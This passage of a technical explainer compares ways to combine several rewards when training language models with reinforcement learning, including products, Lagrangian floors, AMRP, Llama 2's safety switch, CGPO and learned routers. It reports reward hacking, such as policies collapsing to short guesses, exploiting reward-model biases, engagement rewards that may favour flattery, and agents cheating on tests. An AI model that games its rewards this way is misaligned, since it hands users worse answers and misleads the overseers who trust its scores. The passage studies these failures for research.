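If two qualities matter equally and neither is worth much alone, the developer can multiply the two scores or take the lower one. With pass-or-fail rewards these rules are identical, and a response scores 1 only if it passes both tests. With graded scores the rules differ, though both still favour balanced responses. In the question about two medicines, the short explanation with a warning scored (0.45, 0.45) and did not rank first under any weighted sum. It scores 0.20 under the product and 0.45 under the minimum, while the other two responses score 0 under both.

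The drawback is that a policy can learn only from the successes it produces. Before training, only 0.3% of Qwen3-4B's responses passed both tests with the brevity reward. At that rate, if every problem is equally hard, about 98% of groups of eight contain no success, and the policy learns nothing from them. Whatever behaviour first produces responses that pass both tests will therefore dominate, which is how the minimum rule led to guessing.

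Another weakness of the minimum is that it can score right and wrong responses the same. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer, so with the negative-answer reward, every response to the other 95% scores 0. Qwen3-1.7B stalled below the result for the correctness reward alone. Qwen3-4B ended up giving negative answers 76% of the time, which the minimum did not penalise on most problems because a correct positive answer also scored 0.

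A product works better when every prompt has some response that can do well on both scores. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the safety training that OpenAI used for GPT-5. On safety-related prompts, one model scores how well the response keeps to the safety policy, another scores its helpfulness, and the training reward is

$$r = h \cdot s, \qquad h, s \in [0,1]$$

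A refusal can earn a high helpfulness score if it includes an explanation and offers safe alternatives, which the paper calls indirect helpfulness. Even a response to the bomb request can therefore score well on both helpfulness and safety. Before reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to choose between a direct answer, a safe partial answer and a refusal with alternatives, so the policy starts out producing responses that can score well on both. Graded scores also help because they give partly successful responses some credit.

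The scores in the next table are invented, and the weighted sum puts 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.1 on safety.

| Response to the bomb request | Helpfulness | Safety | Weighted sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Blunt refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Overview with one slightly risky detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

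The product rules out working instructions however helpful they are. But it also scores the slightly risky overview above the safe refusal, so it doesn't strictly enforce the safety policy. How risky the trained model's responses can be depends on how much the safety model deducts for small violations.

OpenAI compared this approach with refusal training, using two otherwise matched models and about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The new approach made responses safer on prompts that could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose. On malicious prompts, safety was similar, and the helpfulness of the safe responses rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Some of that increase comes from the scale, which scores a flat refusal 1 and concrete alternatives 3. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's safety policy, rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, against 87% for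 the refusal-trained model. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

This is good evidence for the whole approach but weak evidence for multiplying the two scores, because the two models also differed in their supervised examples and in what counted as a good refusal. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues also did not train a version that added the same two scores.

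### Setting floors with a Lagrange multiplier

A developer may find it easier to state a required level of safety than a weight for it. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the usual form of the problem, which has one primary objective and minimum thresholds for the others:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r_0] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[r_i] \ge \theta_i$$

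The standard method gives each floor θᵢ a Lagrange multiplier μᵢ, which works as a weight that training adjusts. The policy maximises r₀ + Σ μᵢrᵢ, and after each batch the multiplier changes by

$$\mu_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \mu_i + \alpha\,(\theta_i - \mathbb{E}[r_i])\big)$$

where α is a step size. If the average score is below the floor, the weight rises. If it is above, the weight falls and may reach zero. At any moment the policy is still training on a weighted sum, but the developer has chosen the floor and left the weight to the algorithm. This avoids the trial and error that Hayes and colleagues criticised.

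A floor on an average can still produce bad behaviour. Suppose the developer maximises helpfulness on the earlier pair of prompts, one harmful and one ordinary, with a harmlessness floor of 0.75. Answering both prompts gives an average harmlessness of 0.525, which is too low. Always refusing the harmful prompt gives 0.975, which is more than the floor requires. The best policy that meets the floor refuses the harmful prompt exactly half the time and gives out bomb instructions the other half.

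Training may also fail to settle on that policy. Refusing earns a higher combined reward than complying only when the multiplier is above 0.89, so without a KL penalty the policy may swing between always refusing and always complying as the multiplier crosses that value. Moskovitz and colleagues point out that the basic convergence guarantee covers only the average over all training steps, and that it relies on assumptions large models don't meet. Developers normally deploy the last policy, which is why *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence* seeks a guarantee for the last step.

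Floors also need scores whose absolute level is meaningful, which ordinary Bradley-Terry training doesn't provide. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) solve this by training a cost model on human labels of which of two responses is more harmful and whether each response is safe or unsafe. The safety labels push the cost above zero for unsafe responses and below zero for safe ones, so zero becomes a natural limit.

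Dai and colleagues would ideally require every response to have a cost of zero or less. Because reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, they require the average cost plus a margin d to be at most zero. Nine responses with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of +10 average −3.5. They pass if d is 0, even though one of them is clearly harmful, but fail if d is 4. A larger margin makes harmful responses rarer but doesn't exclude them. Human evaluators judged Alpaca-7B, a small open model, both more helpful and less harmful after three rounds of this training. Dai and colleagues also report that the moving multiplier did better than fixed weights.

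Moskovitz and colleagues instead use constraints to stop a reward from rising past the point where it no longer tracks quality. A floor alone won't do this, because its multiplier drops to zero once the reward reaches its target, and training on another reward may then push it higher. They therefore also try exact targets, which let the multiplier turn negative and push the reward back down. In one version, the policy stays as close as possible to the original model while hitting every target. They report better evaluation scores than with ordinary PPO, but they first had to find the targets by measuring quality during training.

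Li and colleagues tested a constrained method based on this work, and it collapsed in all four maths cases in the earlier table. They kept correctness as the main reward and required the auxiliary reward to average at least 0.5. The constraint's multiplier started at 0.5, began to fall once more than half the responses were short, and reached zero within about twenty steps. From then on the policy trained on correctness alone, but it never recovered. It was already writing nine-token guesses, and the correctness reward could only improve those guesses because the policy no longer produced worked solutions to reinforce.

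This shows that a constraint can do lasting damage before its weight disappears. However, the floor required brevity in half of all responses and set no minimum for correctness. Putting the floor on correctness would match the stated priority better, but Li and colleagues did not test this. It might not be enough with GRPO, because GRPO would still favour short guesses in groups with no correct answer. The constrained method did avoid collapse on the two Llama models with the brevity reward, where it kept accuracy above 60%, close to the gate's results.

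### Weights that follow the scores

Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection, or AMRP, needs neither a floor nor a primary reward. Yuan, Fan and colleagues recalculate the weights during training from running estimates of each reward's mean mᵢ, its standard deviation sᵢ and its latest change Δᵢ:

$$S_i = \text{softplus}\big(k_s(\bar m - m_i)\big), \quad V_i = 1 + \lambda\frac{s_i}{m_i}, \quad P_i = \text{softplus}(-k_p \Delta_i)$$

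$$w_i = K\,\frac{S_i V_i P_i}{\sum_j S_j V_j P_j}$$

Here m̄ is the average of all the means, K is the number of rewards, and softplus(z) = log(1 + eᶻ) keeps the result positive. S is large for a reward that lags behind the others, V for one that varies a lot relative to its mean, and P for one that has stopped improving. The default settings are λ = 1 and k_s = k_p = 5.

If accuracy averages 0.25 while format and length both average 0.95, all three are pass-or-fail, and none is changing, the weights are 2.73 for accuracy and 0.14 for each of the others. A correct answer with bad format and length then scores far more than a wrong answer that satisfies both, which reverses the order that equal weights give.

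With GRPO on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, AMRP reached an average maths accuracy of 60.72%, against 37.53% for equal weights and 55.92% before training. Part of this 23-point lead comes from GRPO's poor result with equal weights. The lead was 4.7 points with GDPO and 3.5 with PPO. The earlier fixed weights of 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75 gave 45.92%. Accuracy rose to 57.39% when AMRP started from those weights and then adjusted them, so the adjustments helped.

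The evidence that all three signals are necessary is weaker. Removing any one of them lowered accuracy to between 56% and 57%. But at the default settings, the progress signal hardly changes the weights. A reward that improves by 0.01 per step has a P only about 4% lower than one that stays constant. A 3.6-point drop seems too large for removing such a weak signal, and some of it may be ordinary variation between runs.

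On questions that required cited sources, AMRP beat equal weights on both correctness and citation quality. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, correctness rose from 37.4 to 65.7 and citation quality from 81.0 to 85.4. The gain was much smaller for helpfulness, correctness and coherence because these tend to rise together. Their average was 79.50 with AMRP and 78.92 with equal weights.

AMRP assumes that a lagging reward deserves more weight. In the maths experiments the lagging reward was accuracy, which also mattered most. With Li and colleagues' negative-answer reward, the assumption would initially be wrong. Before training, about 5% of Qwen3-4B's answers were correct and 0.5% were negative, so AMRP's formula would give correctness a weight of 0.46 and the faulty reward 1.54. The weights would shift back as negative answers became common, but the failed constraint shows that this can be too late.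 Yuan, Fan and colleagues did not test a faulty reward, and they say that AMRP doesn't check whether the rewards are valid.

### Better by whose priorities

AMRP improved maths accuracy over equal weights, but it scored lower on format (70.2 against 94.4) and length (69.3 against 94.2). Yuan, Fan and colleagues also report a plain average of the three scores, which is 75.35 for equal weights and 66.75 for AMRP. In a weighted average where format and length count equally, AMRP scores higher than equal weights only if accuracy counts for more than 51% of the total. Against DRBO, an earlier adaptive method, the threshold is 73% for the version that favours recently improved rewards. Prioritising accuracy is reasonable for a maths model, but it is a judgement that someone has to make. The citation results don't raise this problem, because AMRP beat equal weights on both measures.

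The same calculation is possible for Li and colleagues' gate. These are the results for Qwen3-4B with the brevity reward.

| Training reward | Correct | Short | Correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 50.3% | 19.9% | 11.8% |
| Equal sum | 20.7% | 100% | 20.7% |
| Gate | 43.8% | 70.5% | 33.2% |

If the developer judges each model by a weighted average of the first two columns, the gate is best when correctness has between 56% and 89% of the weight. Below that range the equal sum is best, and above it training on correctness alone is best. But this average gives credit for short wrong answers, which most users would find worthless. For those users, the third column is the fairer measure of what the brevity reward achieved, and the gate is clearly best on it. A user who doesn't mind long answers would still do best with the model trained on correctness alone.

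## Sorting prompts by category and giving each its own reward model

The sums, gates and constraints described so far use every reward to score every response, whatever the prompt. Sorting prompts by category lets developers drop the rewards that don't apply to each category. Xu and colleagues argue that the model improves most on a category's goal when developers "exclude irrelevant or contradictory objectives" from that category.

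The argument is strongest for prompts that no fixed weights can handle. In an earlier example, the harmlessness model wrongly treated a question about killing a computer process as dangerous, and no single weight favoured the right response to both that question and the harmful prompt. If only the helpfulness model scores responses to the question, the answer gets 0.9 and the refusal 0.1, and the harmlessness model's mistake has no effect. The router must then classify the question as harmless, but that is probably an easier task, since the router judges only the prompt, and a person can check its decisions before training starts.

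A second reason, according to Xu and colleagues, is that each reward model has its own flaws and stops tracking quality at a different point, so a developer may want different limits and settings for each category.

### Llama 2's switch between two scores

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat model of that name, describes an early form of categorised use. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness (R_h) and one for safety (R_s), both with scores between 0 and 1, and used only one of the two scores for each response:

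$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ is tagged or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15 \\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Meta tagged the prompts in its dataset that might elicit unsafe responses. It then converted the chosen scores back to an unbounded scale and standardised them.

The tag depends only on the prompt, as in ordinary routing. The second condition depends on the response, so the rule doesn't fit the earlier formula, whose weights depend only on the prompt. This second condition is a backstop for dangerous prompts that nobody tagged. The table uses invented scores to show how this works on an untagged bomb request.

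| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Score used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Instructions, clearly recognised as unsafe | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Instructions, recognised as unsafe | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Instructions, not recognised | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The backstop removes the instructions' high helpfulness score in the second and third rows. In the third row the instructions still outscore the refusal, because the rule compares their safety score with the refusal's helpfulness score. In the last row the backstop fails completely.

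On Meta's safety test set, the threshold of 0.15 had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55, so 89% of the responses below it were unsafe, but 45% of the unsafe responses scored above it. On an untagged prompt, only the helpfulness model would score those missed responses. Precision is probably lower on ordinary prompts, where unsafe responses are rarer.

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two goals can conflict. Meta suggests that a single model would have to learn which response is better and also tell adversarial prompts from safe ones. On held-out helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model chose the preferred response 63.2% of the time, compared with 56.2% for the safety model. The gap was smaller on safety comparisons, where the safety model scored 64.5% and the helpfulness model 62.8%, perhaps because the helpfulness model's training data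 included some safety comparisons. These results therefore support matching the reward model to the prompt category more clearly for helpfulness than for safety.

### How CGPO assigns rewards and judges

Xu and colleagues at Meta extended the idea to five categories in CGPO. The method first sorts the prompts into categories that don't overlap. Developers can do this while they collect the data, or give a language model definitions of the categories and ask it to sort the prompts. In the experiments, each category had its own datasets.

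| Category | Prompts | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| General chat | Conversations, trivia and science questions, and XSTest | Helpfulness |
| Instruction following | Synthetic prompts with exact requirements | Helpfulness |
| Maths and coding | Four sets of problems with known answers or tests | Helpfulness |
| Engagement | Conversations from LMSys-1M | Engagement |
| Harmful intent | Prompts used to train the safety model | Safety |

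The engagement model predicts whether users will like a response. To train it, Xu and colleagues fitted a classifier to real users' likes and dislikes, then used the classifier to label pairs of responses.

Three of the five categories (chat, instruction following and reasoning) share a reward model. Xu and colleagues observed that these three are positively correlated and expected one model trained on all their data to do better than three trained separately, but they did not report a comparison. Their choice is consistent with Meta's reason for separating helpfulness and safety, which was that one model may confuse goals that conflict. When goals agree, each can benefit from the other's data.

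The shared reward model is a poor judge of correctness. On one maths problem, it gave 4.75 to a response ending in 15 and 4.59 to a response with the right answer, −15. On a coding task to check whether a number is a perfect cube, it gave a higher score to a long list of supposed cubes than to a short program that Xu and colleagues labelled as high quality. The list gives 13³ as 2163 instead of 2197. The program is also wrong, because it takes a square root instead of a cube root and so rejects 27. Researchers can evidently misjudge code by reading it, which is a good reason to run tests.

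CGPO therefore adds judges chosen for each category. For maths, a rule compares the final answer with the known answer. For coding, the judge extracts the program and runs it on tests. Another rule checks more than 30 kinds of exact instruction, such as answering in two paragraphs. In general chat, one language model looks for needless refusals and another checks answers to the trivia and science questions against known facts. For harmful prompts, the safety classifier LlamaGuard2 checks the response.

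CGPO then combines the judges' verdicts with the calibrated reward, which is the predicted probability that the response beats a baseline. In the version with the optimiser called CRPG (calibrated-regularised policy gradient), a response that fails any judge scores 0. A response that passes them all scores

$$\max\left(1 - \frac{\log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big)}{\mathrm{KL}_{\max}},\; 0\right) R_{\text{calib}}(x,y)$$

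The first factor shrinks the reward as the response becomes more likely under the policy than under the reference model, and it reaches zero at a limit set for the category. CRPG then subtracts the average score of the batch. Suppose a friendly response to the question about Mike's dogs gives the wrong answer, 12 pounds, and has a calibrated reward of 0.8, while a terse one gives the right answer, 10.5, and has a calibrated reward of 0.4. The wrong answer scores 0 because the judges act as gates on the reward model, much like the gates on brevity in the maths experiments. If the right answer is a quarter of the way to its limit, it scores 0.3. The average for a batch of these two is 0.15, so the update makes the right answer more likely and the wrong one less likely.

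Xu and colleagues tried two other optimisers. CODPO applies DPO to the best response that passes and the worst one that fails, and CRRAFT trains the policy to imitate the best response that passes.

CGPO also varies the settings by category. Maths, coding and instruction following have reliable judges and need exploration, so they get a looser KL limit and more responses per prompt than general chat. CGPO computes an update for each category and merges the updates into one.

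### Results on Llama 3.0 70B

Xu and colleagues started from a Llama 3.0 model with 70 billion parameters, after supervised fine-tuning and a short warm-up with DPO. They then ran CGPO and a PPO baseline for 600 steps each, with the same batch size. AlpacaEval-2 measures how often GPT-4 rates the model's responses above GPT-4's own. HumanEval has 164 programming problems. The zero-shot prompt contains only the problem, while the four-shot prompt gives four solved examples first.

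| Measure | Warm-up | PPO | CGPO, CRPG | CGPO, CRRAFT | CGPO, CODPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval-2 wins | 13.3% | 24.8% | 25.9% | 43.2% | 18.1% |
| MATH | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| HumanEval, zero-shot | 0.15 | 0.006 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| HumanEval, four-shot | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| False refusals | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Safety violations | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

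The most striking difference is on zero-shot HumanEval, where the PPO model solved about one problem and the CRPG model about 125. The PPO model could still write working code, since it solved about 108 problems with four examples in the prompt, against CRPG's 116. The fine-tuned model had a similar gap before any reinforcement learning, solving 9% of problems zero-shot and 62% four-shot. Much of the zero-shot failure may therefore come from how the model presents its code. CGPO's coding judge would correct this directly, because it fails any response from which it can't extract a working program.

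False refusals fell from 12% with PPO to 4% with CRPG, but safety violations rose from 3% to 5%. The large drop in false refusals is unsurprising because the training prompts included XSTest, with a judge that penalised needless refusals, and XSTest also inspired part of the false-refusal benchmark.

The three versions of CGPO used the same categories, reward models and judges, but their safety results differed widely. At the extremes, one version had 4% false refusals and 5% safety violations, and another had 24% and 1%. So sorting the prompts did not remove the trade-off between refusing too much and too little. One network still has to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, and here the optimiser strongly affected how readily it refused.

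### Did the sorting cause the gains?

For the PPO baseline, Xu and colleagues merged the training data of all three reward models, trained one reward model on it, and applied that model to every prompt, so the baseline did not use a weighted sum. CGPO with CRPG differed from this baseline in its category-specific reward models, judges, calibrated rewards, update rule and separate settings for each category, any of which could have caused the gains.

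Another run helps to separate the effect of the judges from that of assigning a reward model to each category. Xu and colleagues removed all the judges from CGPO with CRPG and kept everything else, including the assignment of reward models. Zero-shot coding scores fell sharply after about 180 steps, much as they had with PPO. Maths scores still rose, but by less than with the judges. So the coding collapse was prevented by the judges rather than by the category-specific reward models. This is unsurprising, since the reward model used for coding prompts was the same one that gave the higher score to the list of wrong cubes.

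The run without judges covered only maths and coding benchmarks, so assigned reward models may still have helped with chat or safety. The AlpacaEval-2 results give little support for this. CRPG beat PPO by about one percentage point, while switching from CRPG to CRRAFT, which assigns rewards in the same way, added 17 points.

These results don't show that giving each category its own reward model works better than a weighted sum. A developer could add the same judges to a weighted sum and set the reward to zero whenever a response fails any of them. A fair test would train two policies with the same prompts, judges and optimiser, scoring one policy's responses with the reward model assigned to each prompt and the other's with a fixed sum of all three reward models.

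### Two experiments from 2026

Two later studies come closer, although both compare category-specific rewards with one reward model for everything and neither includes a weighted sum.

*Where and What to Reward?* includes two runs on Qwen3-4B-Base in which half of the 5,000 prompts were maths problems and half were open-ended chat. One run scored all the responses with a single reward model trained on human preferences. The other used that model for the chat responses and scored the maths responses with a rule that checks the final answer.

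| Benchmark | One reward model | Rule for maths, reward model for chat |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 78.6 | 81.0 |
| AIME, average of three years | 12.9 | 14.1 |
| OlympiadBench (maths) | 44.3 | 42.5 |
| MBPP (coding) | 56.6 | 59.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 54.0 | 46.5 |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 76.6 | 76.3 |

The rule made little difference in maths. Its lead on MATH500 was 12 problems out of 500, and it did worse on OlympiadBench. The larger change was a loss of 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2, which the paper attributes to the rule. But the two runs also differed in how they scaled chat rewards. The researchers divided chat scores by 20 only in the run with two rewards, to bring them closer to the rule's scale. This could also have caused the loss by giving chat less influence on the shared policy.

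The results seem to conflict with the coding collapse in CGPO, because here training with a learned reward model improved maths about as much as training with a rule did. However, the reward model was newer, and these runs lasted 60 steps, while Xu and colleagues saw the collapse only after about 180. The study therefore provides little evidence about what happens when a policy trains for long enough to exploit a reward model's weaknesses.

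*RLAR* compares more reward models on a mixture of maths, coding, translation and chat. Its hand-made assignment uses answer matching for maths, tests for code and a Skywork reward model for chat. For translation, it uses an equal mix of BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, and a translation reward model called Seed-X. Other runs scored every prompt with just one of Skywork, Seed-X or GPT-5. The table gives the average over nine benchmarks, with and without GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

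| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B, all nine | Llama, without GSM8K | Qwen3-8B, all nine | Qwen, without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 37.8 | 35.0 | 29.1 | 28.8 |
| Skywork for everything | 23.5 | 25.0 | 29.3 | 32.9 |
| Seed-X for everything | 17.3 | 19.3 | 35.1 | 39.5 |
| GPT-5 for everything | 39.9 | 35.9 | 45.9 | 40.1 |
| Assigned by hand | 33.6 | 32.5 | 44.4 | 38.0 |

The hand-made assignment clearly beat using its own chat model for everything, which is the fairest comparison in the table. Against the other single judges, the results are less convincing. On Llama it left the model worse than before training, and GPT-5 did better on both models. (GPT-5 also graded the chat responses and part of the translations, which may have favoured the models it had trained.)

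GSM8K has a large effect on the averages because of a formatting problem. The prompts asked for four hash signs before the final answer on GSM8K and for a box around it on another maths set. Qwen models trained with Skywork or Seed-X learned to use the box everywhere and scored 0 on GSM8K, while the one trained with hand-assigned rewards scored 95.3. A rule that checks the required format has the advantage of preventing this, but a score of 0 doesn't mean that the model had lost its ability to do arithmetic. Without GSM8K, the Qwen model trained on Seed-X alone did slightly better than the one with assigned rewards. Seed-X is a translation model and is unlikely to judge maths well, so some of Qwen's improvement probably came from habits that many rewards would teach, such as putting the final answer in a box.

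Choosing the right type of reward for a category also doesn't guarantee progress. On LeetCode problems, the all-or-nothing reward for passing the tests raised Qwen's score only from 6.3% to 8.5%, while training with GPT-5 as the judge raised it to 21.5%. A policy that rarely passes all the tests gets few rewards to learn from.

### What recent recipes do

Published recipes for large models now commonly assign rewards by type of prompt, but unlike CGPO, they mostly divide prompts by whether a program can check the answer. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using rules to check maths problems with a definite result and tests to check programming problems. For questions with a free-form correct answer, a reward model checks whether the response matches it. For creative writing, which has no correct answer, the reward model is given only the question and the response.

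The *DeepSeek-R1* recipe follows the same approach, with rules for reasoning and separate helpfulness and safety models for general queries. The helpfulness model scores only the final summary, so that it interferes less with the policy's reasoning, while the safety model scores the reasoning as well. This choice of what each model scores doesn't depend on routing, since a weighted sum could use the same division.

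Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists more categories, with over 20 tasks that each have their own scoring criteria, and describes three types of reward. Rules check formats and exact instructions. If a reference answer exists, a language model compares the response with it, which avoids rejecting correct answers for their wording. A reward model trained on human preferences scores the rest. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a version that also reads images, describes a similar division between rules and language-model judges for tasks such as captioning pictures and reading clocks.

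Several reports from 2026 describe going further and training a separate specialist model for each domain. *IronLLM* (2026) describes an instruction-following specialist, whose responses a verifier checks against every constraint in the prompt, and another specialist trained with a reward model for human preferences. *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes agents that work in software environments and get a basic reward from tests, which the developers multiply by scores for the quality of the solution and the agent's behaviour. The reward is zero if they confirm that the agent cheated. Developers who sort prompts by category therefore still have to decide how to combine rewards within each category, and can use a different product or gate for each.

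In most of these recipes, the dataset a prompt comes from determines which reward is used. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) explicitly defines the training domains as a list of prompt sets, each paired with a reward function. *CARE-RL* (2026) instead has a language model read each prompt that lacks a checkable answer and choose a rubric if the prompt contains separate requirements, or an overall judgement if it doesn't. The language model also writes the criteria before any scoring, so all responses to a prompt are scored on the same criteria.

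### Prompts in the wrong category

When prompts are sorted by dataset, a prompt in the wrong dataset is scored by the wrong reward model. Suppose a bomb request ends up in general chat, where only the helpfulness model scores it. With the earlier scores, instructions get 1 and a refusal gets 0.1, so training favours the instructions. A sum with equal weights would have favoured the refusal, by 0.55 to 0.50. If an innocent question is filed under harmful intent, the policy learns to refuse it.

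Random filing errors do less damage than this suggests. The policy sees the prompt but not its category, so if very similar bomb requests are filed under both categories, it learns from a weighted sum of the two rewards, with a small weight on the wrong one when errors are rare. If a share ε of these requests is filed under general chat, giving instructions earns an average reward of ε and refusing earns 1 − 0.9ε. With 10% misfiled, instructions earn 0.10 and refusals earn 0.91. Refusing earns more until the misfiled share passes 53%.

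Systematic errors are much worse. If a router files every bomb request framed as fiction under creative writing, the policy gets no contrary signal on those prompts. It may then learn that a fictional framing makes dangerous instructions acceptable, even if only one bomb request in a hundred uses it. Such errors would barely affect the router's overall accuracy, so developers need to look at which prompts it gets wrong. A backstop like Llama 2's also helps, since it doesn't rely on the prompt's category. However, Meta's version would have missed 45% of the unsafe responses in its test set.

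### Prompts that belong in two categories

Other prompts have no single right category. One of Xu and colleagues' instruction-following prompts asks about the architectural styles of European churches and requires the answer in capital letters. The judge for that category checks the capitals. The factuality judge covers only the trivia and science questions in general chat, so the helpfulness model's overall score is the only check on the answer's content. The question about two medicines would cause a similar problem if it had to go to either helpfulness or safety, because a good response needs both an explanation and a warning.

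A developer could add a category for each combination, but five yes-or-no properties already give 32 combinations. It's simpler to let a prompt have several labels and to add or gate the rewards that go with them, as Leng and colleagues do with their separate list of rewards for each task. But then the developer has to choose weights or gates again, at least for prompts with more than one label.

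Categories can also overlap unintentionally. CGPO's chat and engagement categories both contain ordinary people's conversations with chatbots. The helpfulness model scores one set and the engagement model the other, though the prompts in the two sets may be very similar. Where they are, the policy is in effect trained on a weighted sum of the two rewards, even though each prompt has only one reward model. The weights depend on how many prompts each category contributes and how heavily CGPO weights that category's update.

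### When one reward model is in charge

*Reward Model Routing in Alignment* warns that relying on a single reward model makes its biases easier for the policy to exploit. Sorting prompts keeps each model's flaws out of the other categories, but within a category the policy still depends on one model. This is worrying for CGPO's engagement category, where the reward model predicts users' likes, the kind of signal that OpenAI suspected of favouring agreeable answers in GPT-4o. Xu and colleagues measured engagement with the same classifier that had labelled the reward model's training data, so the high score of 0.81 can't show whether the responses had become more flattering.

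A weighted sum is not necessarily safer than giving each category its own reward model. If two rewards are weighted at 0.5 each, an error of 0.3 in one adds only 0.15 to the total, but the weighting also halves the correct differences in that reward between responses. The second reward protects against the error only if it gives a lower score to the response that exploits it, as a brevity reward would if that response were too long. In a category with one reward model, a judge can provide the same protection.

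Developers can also limit how long they train on preference rewards. DeepSeek-AI found that long training on these rewards could lead to hacking, so it used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final stage. This seems to have been enough for a large gain, as the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 62.1% to 87.6% during the final stage, while its maths and coding scores mostly changed less. If one reward model had scored every category, the same limit would have cut short the training on reasoning, where rule-based rewards stayed reliable for much longer. This is perhaps the best practical argument for sorting prompts, although DeepSeek-AI did not compare sorting with an alternative.

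*RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for reward models, reports that the highest-scoring model is not always the best one to train with. Performance can drop significantly when the reward model comes from a different family of language models than the policy. A developer who picks the top-ranked model for each category could therefore end up with several that suit the policy poorly, and would need short training runs to find out.

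## Letting a learned router pick the reward model

Sorting prompts by hand works when the developer knows which reward model suits each category. With a pool of general-purpose reward models, the best match is often unclear, but an algorithm can learn the choice from data. Methods range from learning how much weight to give each model's score on a given prompt to picking a single reward model for each pair of responses.

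### ArmoRM's learned weights

ArmoRM, a reward model by Wang, Xiong and colleagues, combines 19 objectives using weights that change smoothly with the prompt. In the first of two stages, they froze an existing Bradley-Terry reward model based on Llama-3 8B and trained a linear layer on top of it to predict ratings on each objective. Ratings carry more information than comparisons, since a pair of responses rated 1 and 5 gives the same comparison label as a pair rated 2 and 3.

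The gate is a small network that reads the frozen model's internal representation of the prompt and produces 19 weights. It learns from ordinary preference pairs using the Bradley-Terry loss, which moves the weights towards values that rank the preferred response higher, so the developer doesn't set any of them by hand.

Most of the 19 scores rise with length, and weights that are never negative would pass this bias on to the total. Wang, Xiong and colleagues therefore correct each score before weighting it:

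$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

Each λᵢ is chosen so that the corrected score is uncorrelated with the verbosity score on a reference set of responses. The correction may stop working during policy training, because the policy's responses gradually diverge from the reference set.

On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses, ArmoRM scored 89.0 and the Bradley-Terry model it was built on scored 83.6. The gain was largest on reasoning (97.3 against 86.4) and difficult chat comparisons (76.8 against 65.1), while accuracy on easy chat fell from 99.4 to 96.9. The gate's contribution is unclear because ArmoRM also had the ratings, the length correction and more training data, and the comparison included no version with fixed weights. Wang, Xiong and colleagues also did not train a policy with ArmoRM. In Li, Chen and colleagues' test with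 ten safety rules, fixed weights beat a gating network overall.

Learned weights are harder to inspect than fixed ones. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying the internals of reward models, treats ArmoRM as a stress test for this reason. An ordinary reward model's score rises along one fixed direction in its internal representation, but ArmoRM's direction changes with the prompt. A developer can therefore examine what ArmoRM rewards on a particular prompt, but not what it rewards in general.

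### Routers for small reward models

*Exploring Domain Robust Lightweight Reward Models based on Router Mechanism* (Namgoong, Jung and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of using a router with small reward models, using preference data from five sources. MoRE puts the router inside one reward model, where it sends each input to two of several expert layers and takes a weighted sum of their outputs. RODOS trains a separate reward model for each source and a router that reads the prompt and picks one. ARLISS does the same with adapters, small sets of extra parameters attached to one shared language model, so switching reward models changes only the adapter.

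| Method | Parameters | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One large model | 435 million | 69.7% |
| One smaller model | 185 million | 69.5% |
| MoRE | 207 million | 69.6% |
| RODOS | 1,110 million | 70.0% |
| ARLISS | 197 million | 69.8% |

ARLISS matches the large model with less than half the parameters, as Namgoong and colleagues emphasise, but the smaller model also does this without any router, so the saving comes almost entirely from using a smaller language model. They treat scores less than two points apart as statistically similar, and by that standard all five methods tie. Every method scored about 50% on one of the five sources and over 99% on another, so those two sources could not separate the methods. The more convincing advantage is easier maintenance, because a developer can add a domain by training one new adapter and retraining the router, without touching the other reward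 models. These experiments, too, measured only reward model accuracy.

### How a contextual bandit learns

The routers described so far learn from labelled preferences before policy training starts. LASeR and BayesianRouter instead learn during policy training, when nobody is labelling the responses. Both treat the choice of reward model as a bandit problem.

Contextual bandits are named after slot machines, or one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several machines with unknown average payouts and sees the payout only of the machine just played. A gambler who always plays the machine that has paid best so far may miss a better one, but constantly trying the others wastes money. In a contextual bandit, the gambler also sees some information before each play, and the best machine depends on it. Here the machines (called arms) are the reward models, the context is a numerical description of the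 prompt, and the payout is a measure of how useful the chosen model's labels were.

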